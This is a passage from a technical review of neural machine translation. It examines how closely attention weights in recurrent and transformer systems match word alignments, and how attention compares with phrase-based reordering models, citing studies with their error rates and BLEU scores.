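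Cherry's full set of features made the decoder about four times slower. The version limited to words inside the phrase made it about twice as slow, although Cherry notes that one could compute that version's scores in advance. Ghader and Monz cite the changes to the decoder and the larger tuning set as reasons to prefer their own method, which only replaces numbers in an existing table. They did not test Cherry's features alongside it, and Cherry did not try exposed heads, so it is unknown whether heads would still beat border words if the tuning program set the weights of both.

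## How closely attention follows word alignment in recurrent models

In a recurrent neural system, the attention weights partly serve as a reordering model because they determine which source words contribute most to the next output word. Many researchers have also treated them as word alignments. Bahdanau and colleagues interpret each weight as the probability that the output word is a translation of that source word. Under this interpretation, the context vector is an average of the encoder states over all possible alignments.

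"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" bases its evidence on plots of the attention weights for four English-French sentence pairs. English and French have similar word order, so most of the large weights lay along the diagonal. But "European Economic Area" becomes *zone économique européenne* in French, with the words in reverse order. When the system produced *zone*, the largest weight was on "Area", and it then moved back one English word at a time.

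Luong and colleagues were the first to measure how closely attention matches word alignment over a whole test set. They used 508 English–German sentence pairs from the European Parliament, with manual word alignments from RWTH Aachen University. Because these alignments were made for specific human translations, the researchers forced the decoder to output those translations. They then linked each target word to the source word with the largest attention weight. The alignment error rate (AER) was between 0.34 and 0.39, depending on the type of attention, compared with 0.32 for the Berkeley Aligner, a statistical tool. An ensemble of models translated better than any single model, but its AER of 0.34 was no lower than that of the best single model. Translation had also improved in phrase-based systems without a closer match to human alignments.

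### Six language directions, one of them displaced

Koehn and Knowles compared attention with word alignment for three language pairs in both translation directions. They took strong recurrent systems from the University of Edinburgh, let them translate freely, and aligned the source with the output using the statistical tool fast-align. Their match score is the percentage of output words whose largest attention weight falls on the source word that fast-align aligned with them. Their probability mass score is the total attention weight on the source words aligned with each output word, averaged over the output words.

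| Language paired with English | Match, into English | Match, from English | Probability mass, into English | Probability mass, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |

In five of the six directions, the largest attention weight was on a different word from the one fast-align chose for roughly a quarter of the output, and 35% to 40% of the attention lay outside the alignment. Some of this disagreement must come from fast-align's mistakes, since the comparison used no human alignments.

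German–English is very different. In Koehn and Knowles's example, all the links are off by one position, yet the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation and had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

The recurrent design allows at least two explanations, neither tested in this experiment. The decoder state carries information from one step to the next, so the system could retrieve information about a source word one step before it needs it. The encoder states also contain information about neighbouring words, so a large weight on the next word's state might work nearly as well as one on the word itself. Training rewards only the translation, so it would not correct such a shift. Neither explanation accounts for why the shift occurred from German to English but not from English to German. Ghader did not see the shift in a different German–English system,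 so the language pair alone can't be the cause.

Which output word a set of attention weights belongs to can depend on the scoring function. Luong and colleagues note in a footnote that when the score compared decoder and encoder states, they assigned the weights to the previous output word, which had just entered the decoder. When they used a simpler function based only on the decoder state, they assigned the weights to the word about to be produced. Applying the wrong convention to such a system would make its attention appear displaced by one word.

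### The weights come before the word

A statistical aligner has the complete source sentence and the complete translation. Attention has less to go on, as Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, point out. In their system, the weights at step t are

αₜ = a(yₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁, E)

where yₜ₋₁ is the previous output word, hₜ₋₁ is the previous decoder state, E stands for the encoder states and a is a small neural network. The word yₜ doesn't appear in the formula because the system hasn't produced it yet. The weights therefore amount to a prediction of which source words come next in the translation, and for this reason Liu and colleagues regard attention as a kind of reordering model.

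On Chinese–English sentences with manual alignments, attention had an alignment error rate (AER) of 50.6%, compared with 30.6% for GIZA++. In one sentence, the attention system linked "following" to the Chinese name for Pinochet and the final full stop to a word meaning "in". A full stop is about the easiest token to align when the aligner has access to the target word. Later work supports the explanation that attention aligns poorly because it lacks this access. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) reports that a neural aligner with access to the target words beat GIZA++ on German–English, with an AER of 16.3% against 18.7%.

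This also affects how to interpret experiments with forced decoding. Suppose the decoder has produced "she" and could continue with either "often" or "travels". The attention weights at this step are the same whichever of the two words the human translation contains. If the system ranks "often" higher but the human wrote "travels", large weights on the German adverb will count as a mismatch because "travels" aligns with the German verb. Some of the measured disagreement between attention and alignment therefore reflects a difference in word order between the system's preferred translation and the human one.

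### Two attention variants, three measures

All of these studies found a mismatch, but none examined whether the extra attention was an error or useful context. Ghader and Monz (2017) studied this question in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, using the same 508 sentence pairs but this time translating from German to English. The annotators made 10,534 links and marked 91% of them as sure. About three quarters of the links join one word to one word. Ghader and Monz trained on 4.2 million sentence pairs and used whole words rather than subword units, because parts of speech apply to words. Their four-layer encoder ran in one direction.

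They compared two kinds of attention from Luong and colleagues. The non-recurrent kind follows the four steps of the dot-product example (score, softmax, weighted sum, prediction), and its context vector affects only the current output word. The input-feeding kind saves the vector that combines the context vector with the decoder state, h̃ₜ = tanh(W₁[cₜ; sₜ]), and feeds it back at the next step:

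sₜ = f([h̃ₜ₋₁; yₜ₋₁], sₜ₋₁)

Here f is the recurrent network and yₜ₋₁ is the embedding of the previous word. The new decoder state, and therefore the new attention weights, can now depend on which source words received weight earlier. Luong and colleagues introduced this feedback because attention, unlike phrase-based decoders, kept no record of which source words had already been translated.

AER considers only the largest weight. To compare the whole distribution, Ghader and Monz turned the human alignment into a distribution too. If a target word has links to k source words, each of them gets a share of 1/k and all other source words get 0. If it has no link, every source word gets an equal share. The attention loss is the cross-entropy between these shares, Al, and the attention weights:

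attention loss(yₜ) = −Σᵢ Al(xᵢ, yₜ) log αₜ,ᵢ

The second measure, attention entropy, ignores the human alignment and depends only on how widely the weights are spread:

attention entropy(yₜ) = −Σᵢ αₜ,ᵢ log αₜ,ᵢ

The third measure concerns the translation itself. Word prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the word in the human translation, after the preceding words of that translation:

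word prediction loss(yₜ) = −log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Take a focused distribution over three source words and a more spread one over four. With natural logarithms, the entropy of the first is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. The entropy of the second is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28. The attention loss depends on which words the annotators linked:

| Attention weights | Entropy | Loss, link to first word | Loss, link to second word | Loss, links to both |
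|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.06 |

Focusing attention lowers the loss if it falls on the right word and raises it otherwise, so low entropy alone doesn't indicate agreement with the annotators. As the last column shows, the loss for a word with two links can't fall below ln 2 = 0.69, which it reaches when the weights are exactly 0.5 and 0.5. English verbs had links to 1.2 German words on average and nouns to 1.1, so the measure itself accounts for a small part of any difference between their losses.

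Over the whole test set, Ghader and Monz obtained these results:

| System | BLEU, 2016 news test | BLEU, 508 sentences | AER | Attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recurrent attention | 22.25 | 23.85 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Input-feeding attention | 25.83 | 27.18 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GIZA++ | – | – | 0.31 | – |

Input-feeding attention is much closer to the human alignment, and the system that uses it translates better. The closer alignment may not be the cause, because input feeding also gives the decoder more information at every step, which could improve translation and alignment independently. The comparison with GIZA++ is slightly unfair to attention. Ghader and Monz took one source word for each target word, so when two German words correspond to one English word, even ideal attention would miss a link. GIZA++ ran in both directions with merged results, so it could propose both links.

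### Nouns follow the alignment more closely than verbs

Ghader and Monz next grouped the English words by part of speech, using the input-feeding system. Verbs had almost twice the average attention loss of nouns but a lower word prediction loss, which suggests that the mismatch between attention and alignment was not harmful.

Spearman's rank correlation, calculated within each part of speech, compares how words rank by attention loss with how they rank by word prediction loss. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they have no consistent relation. The correlation was fairly strong for nouns but low for verbs. A noun whose attention departs from the alignment therefore tends to be harder for the system to predict.

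Entropy showed a similar contrast. Attention for nouns was among the most concentrated, and the more concentrated it was, the closer it came to the human alignment. Attention for verbs was more spread out, and its entropy had little relation to how well the system predicted the verb. The same was true of pronouns and particles (such as "off", "up" and the possessive "'s"), which also had fairly low prediction losses.

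The share of attention on the aligned German words makes the differences easier to see:

| English word | On aligned words | On other words |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 73% | 27% |
| Noun | 68% | 32% |
| Adjective | 66% | 34% |
| Punctuation | 55% | 45% |
| Adverb | 50% | 50% |
| Conjunction | 50% | 50% |
| Verb | 49% | 51% |
| Adposition (mostly prepositions) | 47% | 53% |
| Determiner | 45% | 55% |
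| Pronoun | 45% | 55% |
| Particle | 36% | 64% |
| All words | 54% | 46% |

If the attention losses were computed with natural logarithms, the overall average share of 54% would imply an average loss of at least 0.62, well above the 0.25 in the results. The published losses therefore seem to be on some other scale, and only the comparisons between them are informative.

To find out where the rest of the attention went, Ghader and Monz ran a dependency parser on the German sentences and added up the weights by grammatical role. The percentages here are shares of the attention outside the aligned words:

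| English word | Roles that received the most |
|---|---|
| Noun | punctuation 16%, complements of prepositions 12%, attributive adjectives and numbers 10%, determiners 10% |
| Verb | adverbials including negation 16%, punctuation 14%, auxiliary verbs 9%, objects 9%, subjects 9% |
| Conjunction | punctuation 28%, adverbials including negation 11%, joined elements 10% |

For verbs, these roles look like the ones a human translator would check. A translator into English needs the subject to choose between "comes" and "come", and an auxiliary or a negation can change the whole verb group. But subjects received only 9% of the 51% of attention that fell outside the alignment, or under 5% of all attention for a verb. Punctuation received more, about 7%, although a full stop has little effect on a verb's form.

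There is also no baseline for chance. Adverbials, nouns and commas are common in German, so weights scattered at random would often fall on them. The percentages would be more convincing next to each role's share of all the German words. As Ghader and Monz describe it, the count also relies on the German word's role in its own sentence structure, so a subject in a different clause would count as much as the subject of the verb being translated.

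### The most attended word

In his thesis, Ghader also analyzed the largest weight alone. In almost half the cases, the German word with the largest weight was not the one the annotators had linked to the English word. He sorted these cases by the parts of speech of the English word and the German word.

When the English word was a verb, the most attended German word in these mismatches was a noun in 31% of cases, a pronoun in 17% and an adverb in 13%. Ghader thinks the nouns and pronouns are probably the verb's subjects and objects. When the English word was a noun, the mismatches were spread almost evenly over the parts of speech, and 18% of them fell on a different noun. He takes this to mean that the model failed to learn where to attend, and suggests that such cases would benefit most from training on alignments.

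A large weight on the wrong noun counts as an error when the system produces a noun but as useful context when it produces a verb. This distinction may well be right, since a verb depends on its subject in a way that one noun doesn't usually depend on another. But it relies on prior knowledge of grammar, because the weights alone don't distinguish the two cases. Ghader also notes that nouns drew the largest weight for nearly every type of English word, possibly just because nouns are so frequent. The 31% for verbs needs the same correction for frequency as the grammatical roles did.

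Where attention agreed with the annotators, the parts of speech mostly matched for nouns, numbers and adjectives. Verbs again matched less consistently, which Ghader traced to a difference between the taggers. The German tagger separated auxiliaries from main verbs, while the English one put them all in a single class.

### Whether the spread for verbs is useful

Ghader and Monz conclude that attention outside the alignment carries information needed to translate verbs, and that training attention to follow alignments would make the model "forget" it. Koehn and Knowles had expected something similar, because a verb's subject and object can help to disambiguate it. The idea makes linguistic sense, but all the evidence for it is correlational, and each part of that evidence has another plausible explanation.

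The low prediction loss for verbs may have little to do with attention. Verbs include auxiliaries such as "will", "have" and "is", and English has only a handful of these, whereas it has thousands of nouns. After "the talks have", a decoder could give "been" a high probability without using the German sentence. To check this, one could measure the prediction loss of a language model that has only the English words, and see how much the source sentence lowers it for each part of speech. Ghader and Monz did not report such a comparison.

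The low correlation is also weaker support than they suggest. If verbs needed attention to other words, verbs with more of it should be easier to predict, so attention loss and prediction loss would tend to be negatively correlated. We would expect a correlation near zero if the exact weights hardly matter for verbs, perhaps because the decoder state already contains most of what the system needs. A near-zero correlation could also result from helpful and harmful deviations cancelling out. The low correlation does count against the view that the deviations are mostly harmful mistakes.

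Uncertainty about word order could produce the same pattern. German often puts the verb at the end of the clause, and English allows an adverb before or after the verb. Just before an English verb, the system may be uncertain which of the two comes next, and would then divide its weights between the German verb and the German adverbial. Adverbials received the largest share of the stray attention for verbs, at 16%. This is consistent with the need to translate a negation, but equally consistent with uncertainty about the next word.

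An encoder state also contains information about words other than its own. If the encoder reads from left to right, the state for the final full stop can cover the entire sentence. The direction of reading might itself shift attention toward later tokens and punctuation, whose states have accumulated more context. This is an inference from the design, which Ghader and Monz did not test. If it is correct, some of the attention to punctuation would retrieve information about earlier words, and the breakdown by grammatical role would misstate which information the system used.

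Luong and colleagues report a result that complicates this inference. They fed the English source in reverse, so the encoder read the full stop first and its state couldn't depend on any other word. In one example sentence, their non-local attention still put noticeable weight on the full stop and on the adjacent word "reality". Accumulated context can't explain the weight on that full stop. Perhaps the full stop served as a neutral place to put weight, since the softmax forces the weights to sum to 1. Ghader and Monz describe their encoder as similar to this one but don't say whether they reversed the source.

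The direct way to decide between these explanations is to change the attention weights at a verb and see what happens to the translation, as later studies of attention as an explanation have done.

### Training attention on alignments

Another kind of intervention trains attention to stay close to the word alignment. This should improve translation if deviations from the alignment are errors, but harm it, at least for verbs, if the deviations carry information needed to translate verbs. Several groups tried something like this in 2016, and Ghader and Monz cite the mixed results in support of their view.

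Liu and colleagues aligned their training corpus with GIZA++ and added a second term to the training objective:

−log p(y | x) + λ × Δ(α, α̂)

Here α̂ is the GIZA++ alignment expressed as a distribution, Δ measures how far the attention weights α are from it, and λ sets the importance of this term. Cross-entropy, the same function as in the attention loss, worked best for Δ, and they chose λ = 0.3. The trained system does not use the alignment when it translates a new sentence. On Chinese–English news, BLEU rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points on three test sets. With only 30,000 sentence pairs from the travel domain, it rose from 35.9 to 40.7, but the phrase-based system Moses scored higher, at 45.1.

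These gains are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim about verbs, because news text is full of verbs. But the training moved attention only partway toward the alignment. AER fell from 50.6% to 43.3%, so the model could still often attend to other words. The gains may also have a source unrelated to alignment quality. Liu and colleagues point out that the extra term acts in the middle of the network, closer to the encoder than the output words are, so it gives the encoder a stronger training signal.

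In *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016) used nearly the same method on two very different kinds of text. For English–French product titles from eBay, BLEU rose from 18.6 to between 20.2 and 20.9, depending on the loss function and its weight. For German–English TED talks, BLEU rose only from 23.4 to 23.8, and translation error rate (TER) worsened slightly, from 60.1 to 60.8.

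Ghader and Monz attribute the difference to the many product names and placeholders in the titles, which behave like nouns and have one clear counterpart in the source. When the system produced a placeholder for a number or a product specification, it used the attention weights to choose the source content to fill in, and it copied unknown words the same way. A misplaced weight therefore puts the wrong word directly into the translation. A more specific reason for the better scores on product titles may be more accurate copying, in which case the scores would be weak evidence of how attention should behave for ordinary nouns.

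The TED talk result is also less clear than it looks. When Chen and colleagues added alignment training to a system that already had two other improvements, BLEU rose from 24.2 to 24.6 and TER improved from 59.4 to 57.7. They also found that starting with a high weight on the alignment term and reducing it after each pass through the data helped on this task. They attribute this to the system learning the alignment of talks more easily by itself than that of product titles.

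*Alignment-Based Neural Machine Translation* (Alkhouli, Bretschner and colleagues, 2016) is only loosely relevant to this comparison because it replaces attention with two separate networks. The first predicts the jump from the last translated source position to the next, much like a phrase-based reordering model. The second predicts the output word from a window of nine source words around the new position and the five previous output words. After an additional network had rescored the candidate translations, this system beat an attention-based one by 0.2 and 0.9 BLEU on two German–English test sets. On two Chinese–English sets, it scored 0.1 BLEU lower on the first and 0.4 higher on the second, but its TER was 2.8 points better on both.

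A system that translates from one aligned position at a time can therefore compete with attention, at least if it has some context on either side. One of its errors illustrates why verbs might need more context. The German verb *zurückgehen* ("go back") was split into *gehen* and *zurück*, which were too far apart for a nine-word window, and the output had "go" without "back". But the attention-based system also mistranslated this sentence, even though it had all of it available. Alkhouli and colleagues had also used rules in both systems to move German verbs closer to their English positions before translation, which removed much of the difficulty that verbs normally cause.

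*Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports significant improvements in both translation and alignment. In Ghader's account, training on the two objectives separately made translation worse, while training on them together brought small gains. The gains were larger when the researchers first blurred the alignments, spreading some of the target weight to neighbouring source words. This suggests that a strict alignment is not the best target for attention, but it doesn't show that verbs are the reason.

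The mixed results are compatible with Ghader and Monz's explanation but give it little specific support, because the experiments also differ in language pair, text type, amount of data and what they trained. A better test would apply the alignment term only to nouns, numbers and adjectives and leave the attention for verbs free. If attention to other words helps with verbs, this should work better than applying the term to every word. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tried this or broke down their gains by part of speech.

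## Word order in phrase-based and neural translation compared

A phrase-based system builds its translation in the order that the decoder picks source phrases. A neural system doesn't pick source phrases, so attention is the obvious candidate for what determines its word order. Following one sentence through both systems makes it easier to judge how far attention works like a reordering model.

### A German sentence with clause-final verbs

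Durrani and Dalvi (2018), in *Continuous Space Reordering Models for Phrase-based MT*, work through the German sentence *noch weiter gehen zu wollen, wäre ebenso unverantwortlich* (word for word, "still further go to want, would-be equally irresponsible"). They translate it as "it would be just as irresponsible to wish to go further". The German clause before the comma ends with its verbs, *gehen zu wollen*. In the English version, that clause moves to the end of the sentence and starts with its verbs.

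Suppose a phrase-based system splits the sentence into five phrases. If the comma counts as word 6, the translation needs these moves:

| English phrase | German words | Jump | Lexicalized model | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it would be | 7 (*wäre*) | 6 | discontinuous right | discontinuous right |
| just as irresponsible | 8–9 (*ebenso unverantwortlich*) | 0 | monotone | monotone |
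| to wish | 4–6 (*zu wollen* and the comma) | 6 | discontinuous left | swap |
| to go | 3 (*gehen*) | 4 | swap | swap |
| further | 1–2 (*noch weiter*) | 3 | swap | swap |

Durrani and Dalvi give six words as the limit on reordering in phrase-based decoding, so the system can only just make the two longest jumps. If the German began with *in dieser Frage noch weiter* ("still further on this question"), the first jump would be nine words, too long for the system to start with *wäre*. A stored phrase pair such as *gehen zu wollen* / "to wish to go" would supply part of the word order. Bisazza and Federico note that phrase pairs handle many short reorderings this way, but that a long run of words is unlikely to have occurred in the training data.

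If a neural system's attention followed the word alignment, the largest weight would be on *wäre* when the system produces "would", on *unverantwortlich* for "irresponsible", and then on *wollen*, *gehen* and *weiter* for the last part. Attention can move back from *unverantwortlich* to *wollen* without penalty, because the attention formula doesn't include distance.

Real attention does not have to follow this path. In Koehn and Knowles's German–English system, it was off by one position. With the same shift here, the output could still have "wish" in the right place even though the largest weight was on a neighbour of *wollen*.

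### Inputs, outputs and reach

| | Phrase-based reordering model | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on | the words of the phrase pair, in both languages | the decoder state and all encoder states |
| Outputs | probabilities of four orientations | a weight for every source position |
| Scores a move | yes, as part of the total score | no |
| Reach | up to the limit on jumps | the whole sentence |
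| Rare phrases | needs smoothing of the counts | uses vectors and matrices trained on all sentences |
| Record of translated words | exact | none, or only indirect |

Orientation probabilities and attention weights both sum to 1, but the systems use them differently. Each orientation probability belongs to one of several alternatives, and each candidate translation follows exactly one of them. Attention weights instead set the proportions in which encoder states are mixed. If *wollen* gets 0.6 and *gehen* gets 0.4, both states enter the context vector, and the choice of output word then determines which verb is translated first.

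Attention is also more specific about position, because it gives each word its own weight. The lexicalized model classifies both a jump from *unverantwortlich* back to *zu* and a jump back to *noch* as discontinuous left, and only the distance penalty distinguishes them.

Only the phrase-based system gives each word order its own score. A neural system has only the probabilities of the output words, which combine word choice and word order. It can also return to *wäre* or skip *gehen*, which a phrase-based decoder can't do. Input feeding makes these mistakes less likely.

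Neural systems have an advantage on rare phrases largely because they represent words as vectors, which a phrase-based system can also do without attention. Durrani and Dalvi trained a small neural network on sequences of words and reordering operations and added its score to a phrase-based system. The network predicts the next target item from the previous six and a window of seven source items. On three test sets of German–English talks, average BLEU rose from 30.8 to 31.4 with detailed operations, to 31.3 with simple orientations, and to 31.0 without reordering symbols. From English to German, the three versions scored 24.1, 24.1 and 24.0, against a baseline of 23.6. Durrani and Dalvi conclude that most of the English–German gain came from better handling of rare words rather than better reordering. But even the version without symbols had some information about order, because they had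 put its source words in target order.

### Exposed heads and the words around a verb

Ghader connects his studies of reordering and attention through dependency relations. Exposed heads matter for the order of phrases, and when the neural model generates a verb, part of its attention goes to words that depend on the corresponding source word.

The parallel works well for a subject because both mechanisms can use a word linked to the verb. The exposed head of "the chinese government" is "government", which depends on a verb such as "announced". A neural system that produces "announced" may also give some weight to the source word for "government".

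When a phrase contains the verb, phrase-based and neural translation treat the verb's object differently. Ghader's deletion model removes the object "agreement" from "signing a free trade agreement", whereas a neural system places some of its attention on objects when it produces a verb.

This happens because an exposed head is connected upward, to the word it depends on, while the extra attention for a verb goes downward, to the verb's dependents. The reordering model also includes only one of the two related words. Its table has an entry for "government" but none for "announced", so it can't treat a subject differently from an object unless the words themselves indicate which it is.

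The two mechanisms may also use these words for different purposes. The exposed head helps predict where a phrase goes, whereas attention to a subject may help the system choose the form of the verb, which is unrelated to word order.

The evidence for attention is weaker because Ghader and Monz only observed the attention weights, whereas they estimated the effect of exposed heads by changing the reordering table. They also used different language pairs, Chinese–English for exposed heads and German–English for attention.

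### Word order in the translations

Neural systems usually order words better than phrase-based ones. *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) compared one neural system with several phrase-based ones, using professional translators' corrections of their German translations of 600 sentences from English talks. The neural translations needed 26% less editing than those of the best phrase-based system. They also had 50% fewer word order errors and 70% fewer verb placement errors. Verbs are hard to place when translating from English into German because many must move to the end of the clause.

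Edited output is a fairer standard for word order than an independent reference translation. If a system puts an adverb in an acceptable but unusual place, an editor can leave it there, but a comparison with the reference may count it as an error. The study covered only one translation direction. In a follow-up, *Neural versus phrase-based MT quality*, Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2018) added English–French and again identified the reordering of verbs and nouns as a strength of neural systems, while proper nouns remained a weakness.

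In *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation*, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017) compared the best neural and the best phrase-based system from a 2016 news translation competition for each of nine directions between English and Czech, German, Finnish, Romanian and Russian. The test sets had 1,999 to 3,000 sentences, with one independent reference translation per sentence.

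They measured word order in two ways. The first was a similarity score based on Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of words are in the opposite order. They aligned the source with each system's output and with the reference, then compared the resulting orders. A score of 1 means the orders are identical. The second was a count of reordering errors, made with an automatic tool that looks for output words that occur in the reference but in a different place.

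| Direction | Similarity to reference, phrase-based | Similarity to reference, neural | Significantly closer | Reordering errors, neural relative to phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.801 | 0.796 | phrase-based | −8.0% |
| English–German | 0.756 | 0.779 | neural | −21.9% |
| English–Finnish | 0.761 | 0.782 | neural | −12.1% |
| English–Romanian | 0.831 | 0.828 | neither | −15.9% |
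| English–Russian | 0.825 | 0.824 | neither | −6.2% |
| Czech–English | 0.800 | 0.802 | neither | −8.7% |
| German–English | 0.773 | 0.794 | neural | −21.1% |
| Romanian–English | 0.819 | 0.825 | neural | −9.5% |
| Russian–English | 0.796 | 0.807 | neural | −8.5% |

The neural systems made fewer reordering errors in every translation direction, but their word order was significantly closer to the reference in only five. The two measures give conflicting results for English–Czech. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena explain that the error count includes only words that match the reference, while the similarity score covers all words but relies on automatic alignments, which contain mistakes.

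German stands out on both measures, although the phrase-based systems for German were unusually well equipped to reorder words. The German–English system rearranged the source sentence before translating it, and the English–German system built its output as a syntax tree. A phrase-based system without these features might have done worse against the neural one.

Better word order didn't always come with a higher BLEU score. When translating from Romanian and Russian into English, the neural systems ordered words better than the phrase-based systems but scored lower, with 34.1 against 35.4 for Romanian and 28.2 against 29.3 for Russian.

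Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena also measured how much the systems reorder by comparing each translation with a monotone one, which keeps the source word order. The neural systems reordered more than the phrase-based ones in seven of the nine directions. In all nine, both reordered less than the human translators did.

The neural systems' advantage over the phrase-based systems tended to shrink as sentences got longer in every direction except German–English, even though attention can reach any word in the sentence. On English–Finnish, the phrase-based system was ahead for sentences of more than 40 words. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena suspect that subword units contribute to the decline by making the input even longer. The scores measure the overlap of character sequences with the reference, so they don't show whether word order was the reason.

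### How much of the improvement comes from attention

Attention took over the role of the reordering model, but the nine-direction comparison can't show how much it contributed to the neural systems' better word order. Every neural system in the comparison had attention, and these systems also differed from the phrase-based ones in their encoders, decoders and training.

The decoder is a strong alternative explanation for the word order of neural translations. It also acts as a language model, but unlike the one in a phrase-based system, it isn't limited to a context of a few words. After "it would be just as irresponsible", a decoder can give "to" a high probability because English often continues this way, and the infinitive then has to follow. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena scored all the translations with separate neural language models and found that the neural systems' output had lower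 perplexity, meaning it was more predictable, in eight of nine translation directions. The average reduction was about 10%.

The exception was English–Finnish, where the phrase-based system used a neural language model to choose among its candidate translations. This was also one of the two directions in which the phrase-based system reordered more than the neural one, and Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena suggest that the language model may be the reason. If they are right, a component with no attention to the source can change how much a system reorders. The neural system's word order was still closer to the reference.

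Encoder states also carry information about word order, and Ghader found traces of a word's position in the encoder states of trained systems. The earliest encoder-decoder systems had no attention, so any reordering they did must have come from the encoder and decoder states. Attention helped with long sentences, but that could be because it gives the decoder access to more of the source rather than because it controls word order.

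*Implicit Distortion and Fertility Models for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder NMT Model* (2016) offers some evidence that attention affects word order. It reports many cases of wrong attention accompanied by a badly damaged translation. In one Chinese sentence about an election planned for the following year, the largest weight was on the word for "scheduled" when the system produced "would". The weight then jumped to "election" instead of "next year" or the date, and the rest of the translation was wrong. The paper attributes this to the lack of a distortion model, the phrase-based component that penalizes unlikely jumps.

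This explanation is plausible, and a distance penalty might well have prevented the jump. But the attention weights and the output word both depend on the decoder state. If that state was already wrong after "would", it could have caused both the misplaced attention and the bad translation. To test this, one would have to move the attention weight to "next year" by hand and let the system continue translating.

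The same uncertainty affects attempts to measure reordering from attention. *Towards String-to-Tree Neural Machine Translation* (2017) links each output word to the source word with the largest attention weight and uses these links to calculate how much a system reorders. If the largest weight for a verb is on its subject, the verb will seem to have moved even if it has not. Aligning the finished translation with the source, as Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena did, avoids this problem.

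### Adding reordering signals to a neural system

If attention handles word order imperfectly, explicit information about order should help. Durrani and Dalvi tested this on German–English talks, using a recurrent system with attention. They used word alignments to put the German training sentences in English order. In two versions they also inserted reordering symbols into both languages, so the decoder had to produce them along with the words.

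For a new sentence, the English order is unknown. They therefore trained another neural network to turn ordinary German into the rearranged version, with symbols where needed, and passed its output to the translation system. The middle column shows how closely that network's output matched the version derived from the alignments:

| Training text | BLEU of the rearranged German | BLEU of the translation |
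|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | 30.2 |
| German in English order | 50.7 | 27.1 |
| With simple orientation symbols | 45.5 | 25.6 |
| With detailed operations | 41.4 | 28.5 |

All three versions translated 1.7 to 4.6 points worse than the unchanged system. Durrani and Dalvi suggest that errors in the rearranged German are one reason. A score of 50.7 is low for a task that only reorders given words, and when the new order is wrong, the encoder no longer has the original order either.

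Prediction errors may not be the whole explanation, because the version with the lowest score for rearrangement had the best translations of the three. However, the scores in the middle column aren't strictly comparable, since the three texts contain different symbols. Durrani and Dalvi also cite earlier experiments in which rearranging the source harmed neural translation between English and both Japanese and Chinese. The researchers who ran them suspected that rearranging makes the word order noisier and harder to learn from.

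The result therefore means that these signals, with this many errors, did more harm than good. It doesn't show that attention already handles order well enough. Correct order can help. *Explicit Reordering for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that a transformer translates substantially better if its source words are already in target order. That order comes from the translation itself, so the system wouldn't have it in normal use. Still, a transformer that had already worked out the right order would gain little from it.

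Other researchers have put reordering information in the network instead of the text. *Guiding Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Reordering Information* (2019) lists several such attempts, including three distortion models for attention from 2017. *Self-Attention with Cross-Lingual Position Representation* (2020) adds each source word's reordered position to a transformer's position information. The encoder still has access to the original order, so a wrong prediction should do less damage than it did in Durrani and Dalvi's system.

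## Which attention heads carry word alignment in transformers and large language models

Attention in recurrent systems follows word alignment only loosely, and at first transformers seemed to do worse. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) used the same 508 German–English sentence pairs as Luong and colleagues and Ghader and Monz. For translation from German, they measured an alignment error rate (AER) of 42.8% for a recurrent system's attention and 53.4% for a transformer's cross-attention. The transformer's weights were no more spread out (their entropy was 1.73, against 1.75 for the recurrent system), so apparently the problem was that more of the weight fell on the wrong words.

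Researchers have since extracted accurate alignments from ordinary transformers by choosing the right heads and reading them at the right moment. But a head can follow the alignment closely and still contribute little to the translation, so researchers have also changed or removed heads to see which ones affect the translation.

### Choosing a layer

Ding and colleagues had averaged the heads of the last decoder layer. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) averaged the heads within each of the six decoder layers. The fifth layer had the lowest AER for all three language pairs: 32.6% for German–English (against 55.8% for an average over all layers), 17.0% for English–French (against 23.2%) and 33.4% for Romanian–English (against 38.6%).

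In the first three layers, the German–English alignment error rate (AER) was at least 90%, so the largest attention weight rarely fell on the aligned word. Garg and colleagues concluded that these layers mainly represent the output so far, and that only the higher layers retrieve the relevant source words.

The best layer can also come to align words less accurately during training. In a larger English–German system, AER rose from a low of 42.7% after the fifth pass through the data to 66.5% in the finished model. The finished model still translated well, with a BLEU score of 28.7, compared with 29.0 for the published system it was based on.

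### Reading the weights one step later

The error rates in the lower layers are very high because these layers attend to the source word that matches the decoder's input, while the errors are counted against its output. At each step, the input is the word the decoder has just produced, and the output is the next word. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, give the example of *ein Schüler*, "a student". When "a" is the input and "student" is the output, the lower layers give the most weight to *ein* and the higher layers to *Schüler*. Assigning all of these weights to "student" therefore makes the lower layers appear wrong.

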